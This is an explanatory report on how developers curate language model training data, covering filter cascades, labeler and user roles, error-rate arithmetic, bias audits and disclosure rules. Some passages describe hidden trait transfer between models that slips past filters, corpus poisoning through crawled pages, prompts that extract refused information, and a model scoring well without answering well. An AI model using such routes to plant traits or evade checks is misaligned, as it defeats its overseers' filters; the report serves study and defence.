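# Combining automated filters, human labelers and user feedback in curating training data for language models

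## Where filters, labelers and users enter the making of a language model

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting the next fragment of a passage. After each prediction, a training algorithm adjusts the model to make later predictions slightly better. The model's knowledge and behavior therefore depend on the text its developers train it on and the answers they later reward. Data curation means choosing, removing, writing and rating that material.

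Developers curate training data using automated filters, labelers and user feedback. Automated filters are programs that keep, remove or redact text based on a fixed rule or a score. Labelers are people whom developers pay to write answers and to rate, rank or classify text. User feedback is what users of a finished product reveal about its responses, for example by pressing a thumbs-down button or by rephrasing a question when the response doesn't address it.

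Training has two stages. In pretraining, which is much the larger stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Post-training then uses example answers and rewards to shape how the model responds. Beam, a model from the company Reflection, is a useful example of both stages because Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes counts that most developers don't publish.

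### From web pages to a deployed assistant

Developers exclude some text during collection, before any program scores it. In a chart of its privacy measures, OpenAI (2025) lists types of website it excludes, including sites that gather personal data and sites with a reputation for spam, illegal content or harmful material. Reflection collected 245 billion web pages from outside suppliers and Common Crawl, a public web archive. A program extracted the text of each page and deleted exact copies, leaving 97 billion documents.

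Filters did nearly all of the next step. Reflection sorted the documents into mathematics, code, science and general English using classifiers, which are programs that score a text for belonging to a category. It handled other languages separately. The four groups held 111 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Deleting near-copies cut this to 52.7 trillion. Simple rules about features such as document length reduced it to 19.5 trillion, and a second set of classifiers, which scored quality, reduced it to 9.7 trillion. About one in fifteen tokens of the general English text remained.

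Human judgement entered this stage indirectly. Reflection gave a strong language model instructions for telling good documents from bad ones, and checked its judgements against a small set of hand-picked documents. The model then served as a model grader, meaning a language model that stands in for a human labeler, and labeled several hundred thousand documents. A much smaller classifier learned from those labels and scored the rest, to filter tens of billions of pages.

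After adding source code and scanned documents, Reflection had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. It repeated the parts it valued most, and Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in total.

A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training starts by giving it example answers to imitate, and filters, labelers and users all help shape these examples. Reflection began its sample conversations with prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' queries, and had a program play the user for up to 32 turns. Filters then removed conversations in which, for instance, the assistant had guessed at live information it could not look up. For tasks on long documents, outside vendors supplied questions with human-written grading criteria.

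Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers, each answer receives a score, called the reward signal, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This stage rates the model's own output and removes nothing from the corpus. Beam made more than 100 million attempts in the four weeks of its main run, too many for people to rate one by one. For the separate run that shaped Beam's manner and safety, Reflection combined automatic checks, criteria applied by a model grader, and reward models, which learn from judgements of past answers to predict how good a new one is. Reflection's staff inspected the results at intervals and adjusted the criteria when the model learned to score well without answering well.

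Labelers set the standard that such systems copy. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document released with the model, Anthropic describes three tasks for the workers it engages through data platforms: choosing the best of several responses, evaluating safety, and trying to make the model behave badly.

Users enter last, once an assistant is in service. They press its feedback buttons and have conversations that its developer may add to the next version's training data, within the limits of its terms and each user's settings. These conversations are new text, so they go through the filters too. According to OpenAI's chart, the company separates ChatGPT conversations from user accounts and filters out identifying details before training on them. Developers also base tests for later models on difficult conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of safety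 tests that the company modeled on hard cases from real use in which its existing models still responded poorly.

### Why no single layer does all of it

The division of work among filters, labelers and users depends mostly on how much text each can handle. A person who read one document a minute, without sleep, would need about 185,000 years to read Beam's 97 billion documents. A small classifier can score them all, but it repeats any mistake throughout the collection. When Reflection applied a widely used set of rules for web text to the mathematics, code and science pages it had chosen to keep, the rules would have removed between 80 and 88% of the tokens in each group, because formulas and program code do not look like ordinary prose.

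A labeler can take in context that a rule misses, such as whether a passage about poison belongs to a toxicology course or whether an answer that sounds kind is also true. Reflection's hand-picked test documents included well-written pages on taboo subjects because a classifier easily mistakes an unpleasant topic for a bad text. But people can review only a small part of the data this carefully, and somebody has to choose that part in advance.

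Users bring requests that no developer planned or thought to write down, in the proportions that occur in actual use. They also know whether an answer met their need. However, they cannot judge text they never see, and they have no particular reason to give feedback when a response is pleasant but wrong.

### Removing a text and teaching a response

The layers differ in which problems they can address and in what they change about a model. A pretraining filter affects what the model knows, while ratings in post-training mostly affect what it does with that knowledge. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a paper critical of these controls, states that a model therefore cannot generate information absent from pretraining unless later training or the context of a request supplies it.

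OpenAI uses both methods to protect personal data. A program masks names, phone numbers and similar details in the corpus, so that the model is less likely to learn them. In post-training, the company teaches the model to refuse requests for private information, even when that information is available online. Only this training covers cases where a phone number that the filter removed reaches the model again through a web search or a document that a user pastes in. But refusal training does not remove what the model has already learned, and people can sometimes extract it with a cleverly worded prompt.

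Post-training is also more precise than filtering. Deleting every text on a subject makes the model less useful to students and criminals alike, while post-training can limit its help to criminals and still serve students, though imperfectly. Reflection trained Beam on harmful and harmless requests together, five harmful for each harmless one. During reinforcement learning, the rate at which the model handled harmful requests safely rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The company later merged two specialized versions of the model, which reversed roughly half of the safety gain and most of the drop in answering harmless requests. If a text was left out of the corpus, a developer can't make a comparable adjustment without adding it back and training again.

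Beam's own safety filters covered only sexual material and personal data, and Reflection leaves detection of other individual harms to future models. Beam's restraint on requests about weapons therefore depends mainly on post-training, where safety examples made up 1.6% of the sample answers for the version that taught it such behavior.

### Measuring a check

Four measures recur in tests of filters, labelers and model graders. The base rate is the share of items that are harmful before any checking. Recall is the share of harmful items that a check catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

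Suppose that a corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 harmful ones, a base rate of 0.1%. A filter flags 3,000 documents, of which 900 are harmful. Its recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%, and its precision is 900 out of 3,000, or 30%. If the filter is applied to a corpus of the same size with ten times as many harmful documents, and its error rate on each kind of document stays the same, recall remains 90% but precision rises to about 81%, because a larger share of the documents are harmful. Precision is therefore a poor guide to how the filter would perform on another corpus unless the base rate is also reported.

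Rarity also makes recall hard to measure. One of Reflection's detectors looked for scanned pages where the text-recognition software had got stuck repeating itself. A random sample would have contained too few of these pages to estimate how many the detector missed, so the company oversampled suspicious pages and then weighted the results to match the full collection. The detector reached 92.0% recall and 89.5% precision, and it wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. These figures imply that about half a percent of all pages were faulty. If the detector had wrongly flagged just 1% of clean pages, two thirds of its flags would have been mistakes.

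Kappa guards against a different illusion. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, two linguistics students separately decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, and yet kappa was only 0.46. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two people who each choose the same one of two answers five times in six will agree on 72% of items by chance. The students agreed on 85%, which is 13 of the possible 28 percentage points above chance, or 0.46. Reflection's model grader scored 0.82 against the hand-picked documents, but the comparison favors the grader because the company had chosen documents with unambiguous verdicts, whereas the audit used sentences chosen because automated systems disagreed on them.

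### What developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Enforcement began in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, pages from the company's own crawler (a program that downloads web pages), material from partners, text generated by earlier GPT models, and work by professionals and vendors. OpenAI writes that its measures for removing illegal content "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. This wording leaves unclear which of these measures it applied.

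Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, licensed data, synthetic text, and physical texts the company acquired. It also mentions preference data from reinforcement learning, but not the people who produced it. The earlier system card for Claude 4 (2025), quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, named data-labeling services and paid contractors among the sources. Anthropic describes its handling of illegal content in a single sentence about "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

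OpenAI and Anthropic both train on user data, but when a form asked whether interactions with the model itself had gone into its training, OpenAI ticked "no" and Anthropic ticked "yes". Each company filled in the form on or before the day its model went on sale, so they may have answered differently because they read the question differently.

| | Beam (Reflection) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) |
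|---|---|---|---|
| Text in training | 23.8 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Amount removed for low quality | Token counts at each step | No figure | No figure |
| Amount removed as harmful, private or illegal | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Error rates of filters | For two detectors of faulty scanned pages | None | None |
| Data from users | Prompts from a public collection | ChatGPT and Codex interactions, subject to settings | Feedback reports, and chats that users allow |

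Even Reflection, the most open of the three, gives less detail about safety filtering than about quality filtering. It reports the share of text that each quality filter removed and the error rates of its page detectors, including how often it discarded a good page as blank. For safety filtering, it names the categories but omits the thresholds (the scores above which a filter removes a text), the amounts removed and the error rates, such as how often it discarded a sex-education page as pornography.

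The gaps in the two public summaries are partly due to the form they follow. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, but it protects as confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" and asks for sizes only in three very broad ranges. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the law's stated purpose is to let people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Details such as a filter's recall are of little use to a copyright holder.

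Still, developers may disclose more than the form requires, and some have completed it better than others. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an ongoing assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, grades the summaries from A+ to F. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's received a C and a D+, while the small developer Pleias earned an A+ on both. The lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 other models that, on its preliminary analysis, needed one but had none. Even before the law was enforced, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of major developers, placed training data among the subjects on which they were most opaque.

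The missing numbers matter most where a developer credits data curation with making a model safer. In its system card, OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to improvements that range from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. The card's section on training data has one sentence about filtering, which mentions a processing pipeline and the reduction of personal information. Outsiders cannot tell from this how much of the improvement, if any, came from the data.

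## How automated filters choose text to remove, and their errors

The simplest filters check only whether a web address or a word appears on a list. More expensive filters analyze more of the text and can distinguish more cases, but running them on billions of pages costs more than most developers will pay. Developers therefore run a large corpus through several kinds of filter in turn, usually starting with the cheapest.

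### Five methods, from cheapest to dearest

A site list filters pages by address alone. The developer lists websites to exclude, and a program drops every page from those sites. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) describes one such list, which the makers of the RefinedWeb corpus compiled semi-automatically. The makers of the BLOOM model did the reverse and held hackathons at which language researchers listed sites worth including. Both kinds of list miss sites that nobody has listed, and because they apply to whole sites, they also miss abusive comments on sites with a good reputation.

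A word blocklist filter searches text for a fixed set of words and removes the text if it finds even one. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two such lists over sentences from Common Crawl. The Shutterstock list, which the makers of the public corpus C4 used, most often matched words such as "sex", "porn" and "nude". A list drawn from Hatebase, a database of slurs, most often matched "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white", so a hate speech filter that uses it can flag a sentence about a wedding.

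Word matching also can't separate a claim from its rebuttal. For *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search engine for already filtered web corpora. When they searched one corpus for "vaccines cause autism", the top results included a page headed "Japanese Data Show Vaccines Cause Autism" and another with the question of whether vaccines cause autism and the answer "No". A search of German pages for a rude phrase meaning "shut up" returned a translation page and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it.

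A quality classifier scores documents by how closely they resemble text from a trusted source. To train one, the developer collects pages from a source such as Wikipedia or the sites that Reddit users have linked to and upvoted, and adds random web pages for contrast. A program converts each document into numbers that reflect its words, then learns a weight for each number so that the weighted total is high for the trusted pages and low for the others. The developer then uses these weights to score new documents. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-3.

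A text's resemblance to Wikipedia is a weak indicator of whether it is harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained two quality classifiers on 100,000 documents each and compared their choices with those of filters built to detect harmful language. The classifier modeled on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but, according to the paper's table, only 9.5% of those the harm filters had flagged (the paper's text implies 6.5%). The classifier modeled on Reddit links removed 45% of all sentences and 30.7% of the flagged ones. Both classifiers were therefore more likely to keep a flagged sentence than an average one. Much of what quality classifiers discard is probably harmless text that is clumsy or commercial, while they keep fluent prose regardless of what it argues.

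Small toxicity classifiers learn the same way, but from examples labeled for harm. The classifier used to filter Dolma, a public corpus, was trained on the labeled Jigsaw dataset and runs on FastText, a very fast program that scores a text mainly by the words in it. HateBERT is larger and takes the surrounding words into account. It learned abusive language from banned Reddit communities. These classifiers can catch an insult that contains no blocklisted word, but they detect only the kinds of harm covered by their examples.

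Automated filters for harmful text often disagree about which sentences to flag. On the same Common Crawl sentences, Google's Perspective API flagged 459, a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Developers who choose one of these tools therefore adopt its definition of harm, often without having written down their own.

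The most expensive method is to give a large language model a written policy and have it classify each page. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) did this at Microsoft with GPT-4o in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. Under their policy, the model labels each page safe, topical or toxic for each of five types of harm. A topical page discusses a harm without promoting it, such as a news report on a riot or a guide to recovering from an eating disorder. The prompt included worked examples and an instruction to reason before answering.

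In a test on 491 web pages labeled by two specialists, the prompted model found 79% of the toxic pages, with a precision of 87%. Perspective API, which the team ran on pieces of 500 characters because it handles short texts best, found 51%, with a precision of 80%. The prompted model's recall was lower for some types of harm, at 57% for ideological harm, which includes misinformation, and 61% for hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues attribute the errors on hate and violence to pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it. Given the same instructions, Google's Gemma 2, which the policy was not written for, found only 23% of the toxic pages. Models have improved a lot since, so these scores probably understate what the method can do now, but a developer who changes models would still have to test the policy again.

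Mendu and colleagues then applied the policy to three million pages, which gives an idea of what keyword filters leave behind. The model labeled 4.1% of pages toxic in raw Common Crawl, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, two public corpora that had been through keyword filtering. Sexual material, which the word lists target, made up 2.2% of Common Crawl but only 0.5% of C4 and 0.9% of FineWeb. The other categories did not drop consistently. Toxic pages on self-harm, for example, made up 0.9% of Common Crawl, 0.4% of C4 and 1.6% of FineWeb, and those on hate and violence were slightly more common in both filtered corpora than in the raw one. These rates are approximate because they are based on the model's own labels, but *Safety Pretraining* (2025) also reports that toxic content remains in corpora after filtering by web address and bad words.

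Scoring text with a small classifier takes far less compute than having a language model comment on it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, scored a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens with a small safety classifier in about 579 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor). They also had a mid-sized language model write a short comment on 51.4 million of the documents, about a twentieth of that text, which took about 13,000 GPU-hours. A one-word verdict would take less compute than a comment, but the model would still have to process every document.

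### Combining cheap and expensive checks

A cascade saves money by running an inexpensive check on all the text and passing only what it flags to a more expensive check. The first check should have high recall, even if most of what it flags is harmless, because any harmful text it misses never reaches the second check. Mendu and colleagues used a cascade to find pages for their test. They first asked the model to flag any page even remotely connected with a listed harm, which reduced one million pages to about 50,000. They then drew a sample across the different topics for their two specialists, who served as the more expensive check.

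The broad prompt missed none of about 200 pages in a trial. Even if those pages had been typical, this result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.5%. But the team had found the pages by searching for the topics in its own policy, so the sample would have left out harmful pages that don't use the expected vocabulary.

Recall also falls with each stage. If the first check catches 95% of harmful documents and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. The loss is smaller if both checks miss the same documents and larger if the second misses more of the documents that the first passes on.

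Another way to save money is to use the large model only to label training examples for a small classifier, as Reflection did for quality. Mendu and colleagues trained a classifier called HarmFormer on 253,000 pages that their prompted model had labeled. On toxic pages, HarmFormer matched the large model's labels with 88% precision and 81% recall, compared with 63% and 29% for HateBERT before any such training. But HarmFormer also learned the large model's mistakes. Most of its false alarms were again pages that reported on hateful acts or statements.

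### Removing a document, a passage or a token

Once a filter flags something, the developer has to decide how much to delete. Deleting the whole document is simple and leaves no fragments, but it can remove a long discussion thread because of one comment. Deleting only the flagged passage keeps the rest, but what remains may no longer make sense. This approach can also miss harmful instructions spread over several passages that look innocent on their own.

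The size of the text unit also affects the number of errors. To score a whole page with Perspective API, Mendu and colleagues took the highest score among its passages. Under that rule, each extra passage adds another chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless documents that are 20 passages long. Long texts such as books and court judgements are therefore the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

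A developer can also work on single tokens, as OpenAI does when it masks names and phone numbers. For other kinds of harm, researchers have tried letting the model process individual tokens as context without training it to produce them. Minder and colleagues did the same with whole documents for a comparison model, keeping harmful documents in the data stream but not updating the model on them. Anthropic's filtering experiment and the *Deep Ignorance* project trained models on filtered text to test whether removal makes the finished model safer.

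### Base rates and thresholds

Most filters look for something rare, so even a low false alarm rate can make most of their removals mistakes. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless documents. It catches 950 harmful documents and misses 50. It also removes 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Only 950 of the 10,940 documents removed are harmful, so the precision is about 8.7%, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all documents correctly.

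Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of this table shows the same filter. The other two rows show invented but plausible results for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Harmful removed | Harmful missed | Harmless removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
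| Middle | 95% | 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44.5% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one removes 40 more harmful documents, but also almost 40,000 more harmless ones. A cascade offers a better tradeoff. If the filter at its middle setting passes the 10,940 documents it flags to a large model that recognizes 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the two together remove 855 harmful documents and about 500 harmless ones. Precision rises to 63%, and the large model processes only 1.1% of the corpus.

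Minder and colleagues' small classifier, SafeLM, scores each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and it put 1.0% of documents at level 5. When a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, relabeled 975 of these, it judged 2.7% to be severe and 61% benign. SafeLM's typical mistakes were website ownership records, search engine spam, chemical safety data sheets, and program code. If the larger model was right, correctly identified severe documents made up about one in 3,700 of the corpus, and a classifier needs a very low false alarm rate to pick out something so rare. The audit did not cover documents that SafeLM had scored below level 3, so it gives no estimate of how many harmful documents the classifier missed altogether.

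The team kept a low threshold anyway and treated everything from level 3 upward as harmful. In its main experiment, it inserted a short moral comment into each of these documents instead of deleting them, and a needless comment on a safety data sheet does little damage. The right threshold depends on what happens to flagged text and on whether the false alarms are scattered or concentrated. Losing 1% of harmless text at random would barely affect a model, but the same number of documents could include most of a corpus's pages on sexual health.

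Published precision figures need caution because a filter's precision depends on how much of the text is toxic. On a public set of test sentences, 31% of them toxic, HarmFormer had a precision of 64% and a recall of 84%, which means it wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless sentences. Mendu and colleagues estimate that about 4% of Common Crawl pages are toxic. With the same error rates there, HarmFormer's precision would be about 14%. Its actual precision would probably be higher, because harmless sentences in a moderation test tend to be harder to classify than ordinary web pages.

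### What developers report about their filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the filtering methods developers say they use into eight strategies. Four are site blocklists, rules such as word lists, quality classifiers and toxicity classifiers. Two others avoid the worst of the web by selecting sources. Some developers train only on established sources, as Google did when it trained BERT on Wikipedia and books, and others start from pages that people have recommended, such as popular links on Reddit. The seventh strategy involves people in making the dataset. In the eighth, developers state that they filtered according to their own safety policy but don't specify the method.

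Developers disclosed more about how they filtered harmful content for a time, and then less. Reports on early models such as BERT don't discuss harmful content in training data. After a widely read critique of large language models in 2021, a number of developers described their filters in detail, and some released the code. C4 was available in both filtered and unfiltered versions, which let outsiders examine what had been removed. Later reports mostly keep to general statements. Google's report on Gemma mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" without further detail. The survey found no mention of a strategy for handling harmful content for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Dolma was an exception, and its developers also checked how their toxicity classifier treated different dialects of English.

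The latest reports surveyed are from early 2025, but the habit has continued. In November 2026, Reflection wrote that it had used automated filtering to "detect, remove, or redact content", which could describe any of the methods above except selection.

### Whose mentions the filters remove

Because developers rarely publish what their filters delete, Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl and found every mention of a person they could identify in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample had about 128,000 such mentions. They measured what share of these mentions each filter would remove, by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group consists of people from formerly colonized countries and minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

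| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality, modeled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
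| Quality, modeled on Reddit links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Three of the five filters for harmful language removed mentions of women at roughly two to four times the rate for men of the same origin. The difference was negligible with Perspective API. Both quality classifiers removed more mentions of men than of women.

Some of the gap comes from the subject matter. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which isn't among the most common occupations in the unfiltered sample. Any accurate filter for pornography will remove those mentions, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removal isn't necessarily bad. The overall balance also changes little. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and, by the rates in the table, 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list, so most of the imbalance was already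 in the unfiltered text. The filters do affect which women are mentioned in the remaining text, and in what contexts. The test covers only people with a Wikipedia page, so it can't show what happens to mentions of everyone else.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), by Stranisci, Hardmeier and three other researchers, extended this work. It audited four filters (the two word lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT) and three guardrail models, which screen the inputs and outputs of a finished system: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge. The researchers ran all seven on single sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender or a place of origin.

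The guardrails first checked about 257,000 sentences that no filter had flagged, and each classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe classifications were for intellectual property or privacy, and nearly a quarter of Qwen3Guard's were for political sensitivity. The four filters target none of these categories. However, three quarters of MD-Judge's unsafe classifications were for representation and toxicity, which the filters do target. For example, an advertisement for cannabis sweets passed all four filters, but two guardrails classified it as unsafe and the third as controversial.

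The audit also found that several systems flagged sentences about some groups much more often than sentences about others. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5%. Sentences about Central America had the highest rates of all, at 99.3% with the Shutterstock list and 95.9% with Llama Guard. Llama Guard flagged 26.2% of sentences about other regions.

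The researchers calculated these rates only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The 99.3% rate for Central America therefore means that the Shutterstock list flagged almost all the sentences about Central America in that sample, not that it would remove almost all such sentences from a whole corpus. The rates for different filters also depend on one another, because a group whose sentences rarely contain slurs will have a higher share of Shutterstock matches in such a sample. The differences between groups varied by filter. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%), and HateBERT flagged almost nothing in either group. The figures for the guardrails are better evidence of bias because the guardrails had no part in choosing the sample, but these figures too describe only text that some filter had flagged.

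The researchers compared the systems' results with the judgments of the two linguistics students on 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a description of how a doctor examines a wart, which one of the students wanted to keep as health information. The students most often kept a sentence because it held practical information or expressed a political view.

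The sample favored sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% does not estimate how often these filters are wrong in general. The verdicts also came from only two students, whose kappa was only 0.46. They weaken the audit's first finding as well. If people would keep nine in ten of the sentences that a guardrail flags, a flag is poor evidence that the filters have missed something harmful. The verdicts are still consistent with harmful text being rare. When it is, most of what a filter flags will look acceptable to a careful reader, and the important question is which acceptable texts are lost.

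### Harm that the text does not show

Experiments on subliminal learning show that text can also pass on a trait without any visible trace of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. A program removed every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this was between 23 and 38% of the data. The researchers then trained a student, a second copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers and asked it to name its favorite animal. The student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than an untrained copy, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers with broadly harmful behavior also passed that behavior on through numbers, even after the researchers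 had removed numbers with negative associations.

One explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that starts from the same model can imitate those choices most easily by moving toward the same internal state, which also gives it the preference. The changes are hard to find in the data. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* and trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's numbers from an ordinary model's. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

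A student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from ordinary prose, even after filtering. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher with a favorite animal paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model scored the paraphrases for faithfulness and kept only those above 0.95 out of 1, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. Students trained on the remaining text favored dolphins by 19 points more than students of a neutral teacher did, and eagles by 11 points more. The effect was under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A filter that checks meaning would not have flagged this text as favoring dolphins, because the text insults them.

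Researchers disagree about how much this effect matters in real training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on. In the paper's tests, the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the whole model was trained. It also depended on the instructions before a question. A student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in about 50% of answers when the instructions were the same as in training, and in 13% when there were none. Van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA and still found large differences between models. An Alibaba model went from naming Donald Trump as its favorite politician in 0.06% of answers to naming him in 78%, while a Mistral model hardly changed with any teacher.

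*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight further kinds of task and presents a method that detects and prevents it without making the student model worse at the task. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, detected a transfer through a model grader's scores alone in 17 of 48 set-ups, though the students' actual answers changed little.

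Current evidence suggests the risk is greatest in post-training, where developers often train a model on text from a closely related model. Pretraining adjusts the whole model and draws mostly on text by unrelated authors, and none of these experiments found the effect under such conditions. But the two stages share some sources. OpenAI, for example, lists text from earlier GPT models among its training data. People can also poison a corpus deliberately by publishing pages for crawlers to collect, and Altemir Marinas and colleagues warn that false or misleading content can enter training data this way. Reading each text more closely is not enough in either case. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where every text came from and testing the model that wrote it for unwanted traits.

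## What removing text before training does to the model

A filter's recall and precision describe only the text it removes. To measure the filter's effect on a model, researchers train two copies of the model from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, and give both the same tests. This is expensive, so published comparisons mostly use models far smaller than the ones companies sell.

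### How much hazardous knowledge a filter removes

Anthropic made such a comparison for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) first compared six ways of finding this text. The method that used the least compute counted dangerous names in a document, and the one that used the most asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag violations of written rules. The team had no labeled documents to test these methods on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions to produce harmless documents, and a version trained only to be helpful answered weapons-related questions to produce harmful ones.

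On these documents, the prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) A much smaller model that the team trained on labeled examples scored 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team ran the small model on everything and tried adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step.

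The second step failed on real pretraining data. A model trained on text filtered in two steps did slightly better on the hazard test than a model trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt. Unlike an answer to an exam question, a web page often covers more than one topic. If the prompted model was used to confirm or clear what the small classifier had flagged, it must have cleared much of the harmful text.

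The team therefore kept the small classifier alone. Its hazard test was WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. At the chosen threshold, filtering reduced the model's accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Anthropic reports the result as a 33% relative reduction, which it calculates from the part of each score above chance:

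- Without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- With filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- Relative reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

Subtracting chance is reasonable, but the unfiltered model scored so little above chance that a drop of 2.9 points becomes a relative reduction of a third. Each accuracy figure has a margin of 0.4 points, and if these margins are standard errors, the relative reduction could easily be 28% or 39%. The unfiltered model's low score also makes the result weak evidence about models that can answer most of the questions.

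Filtering did not significantly reduce the model's performance on prose, code, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. Mathematics results varied across filtering thresholds without a clear pattern.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect with a cruder filter. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 550 billion tokens each. To build a blocklist, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any document containing at least two of these terms went to a classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. Almost 92% of pretraining documents had fewer than two terms and skipped the classifier, so running the classifier took only 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

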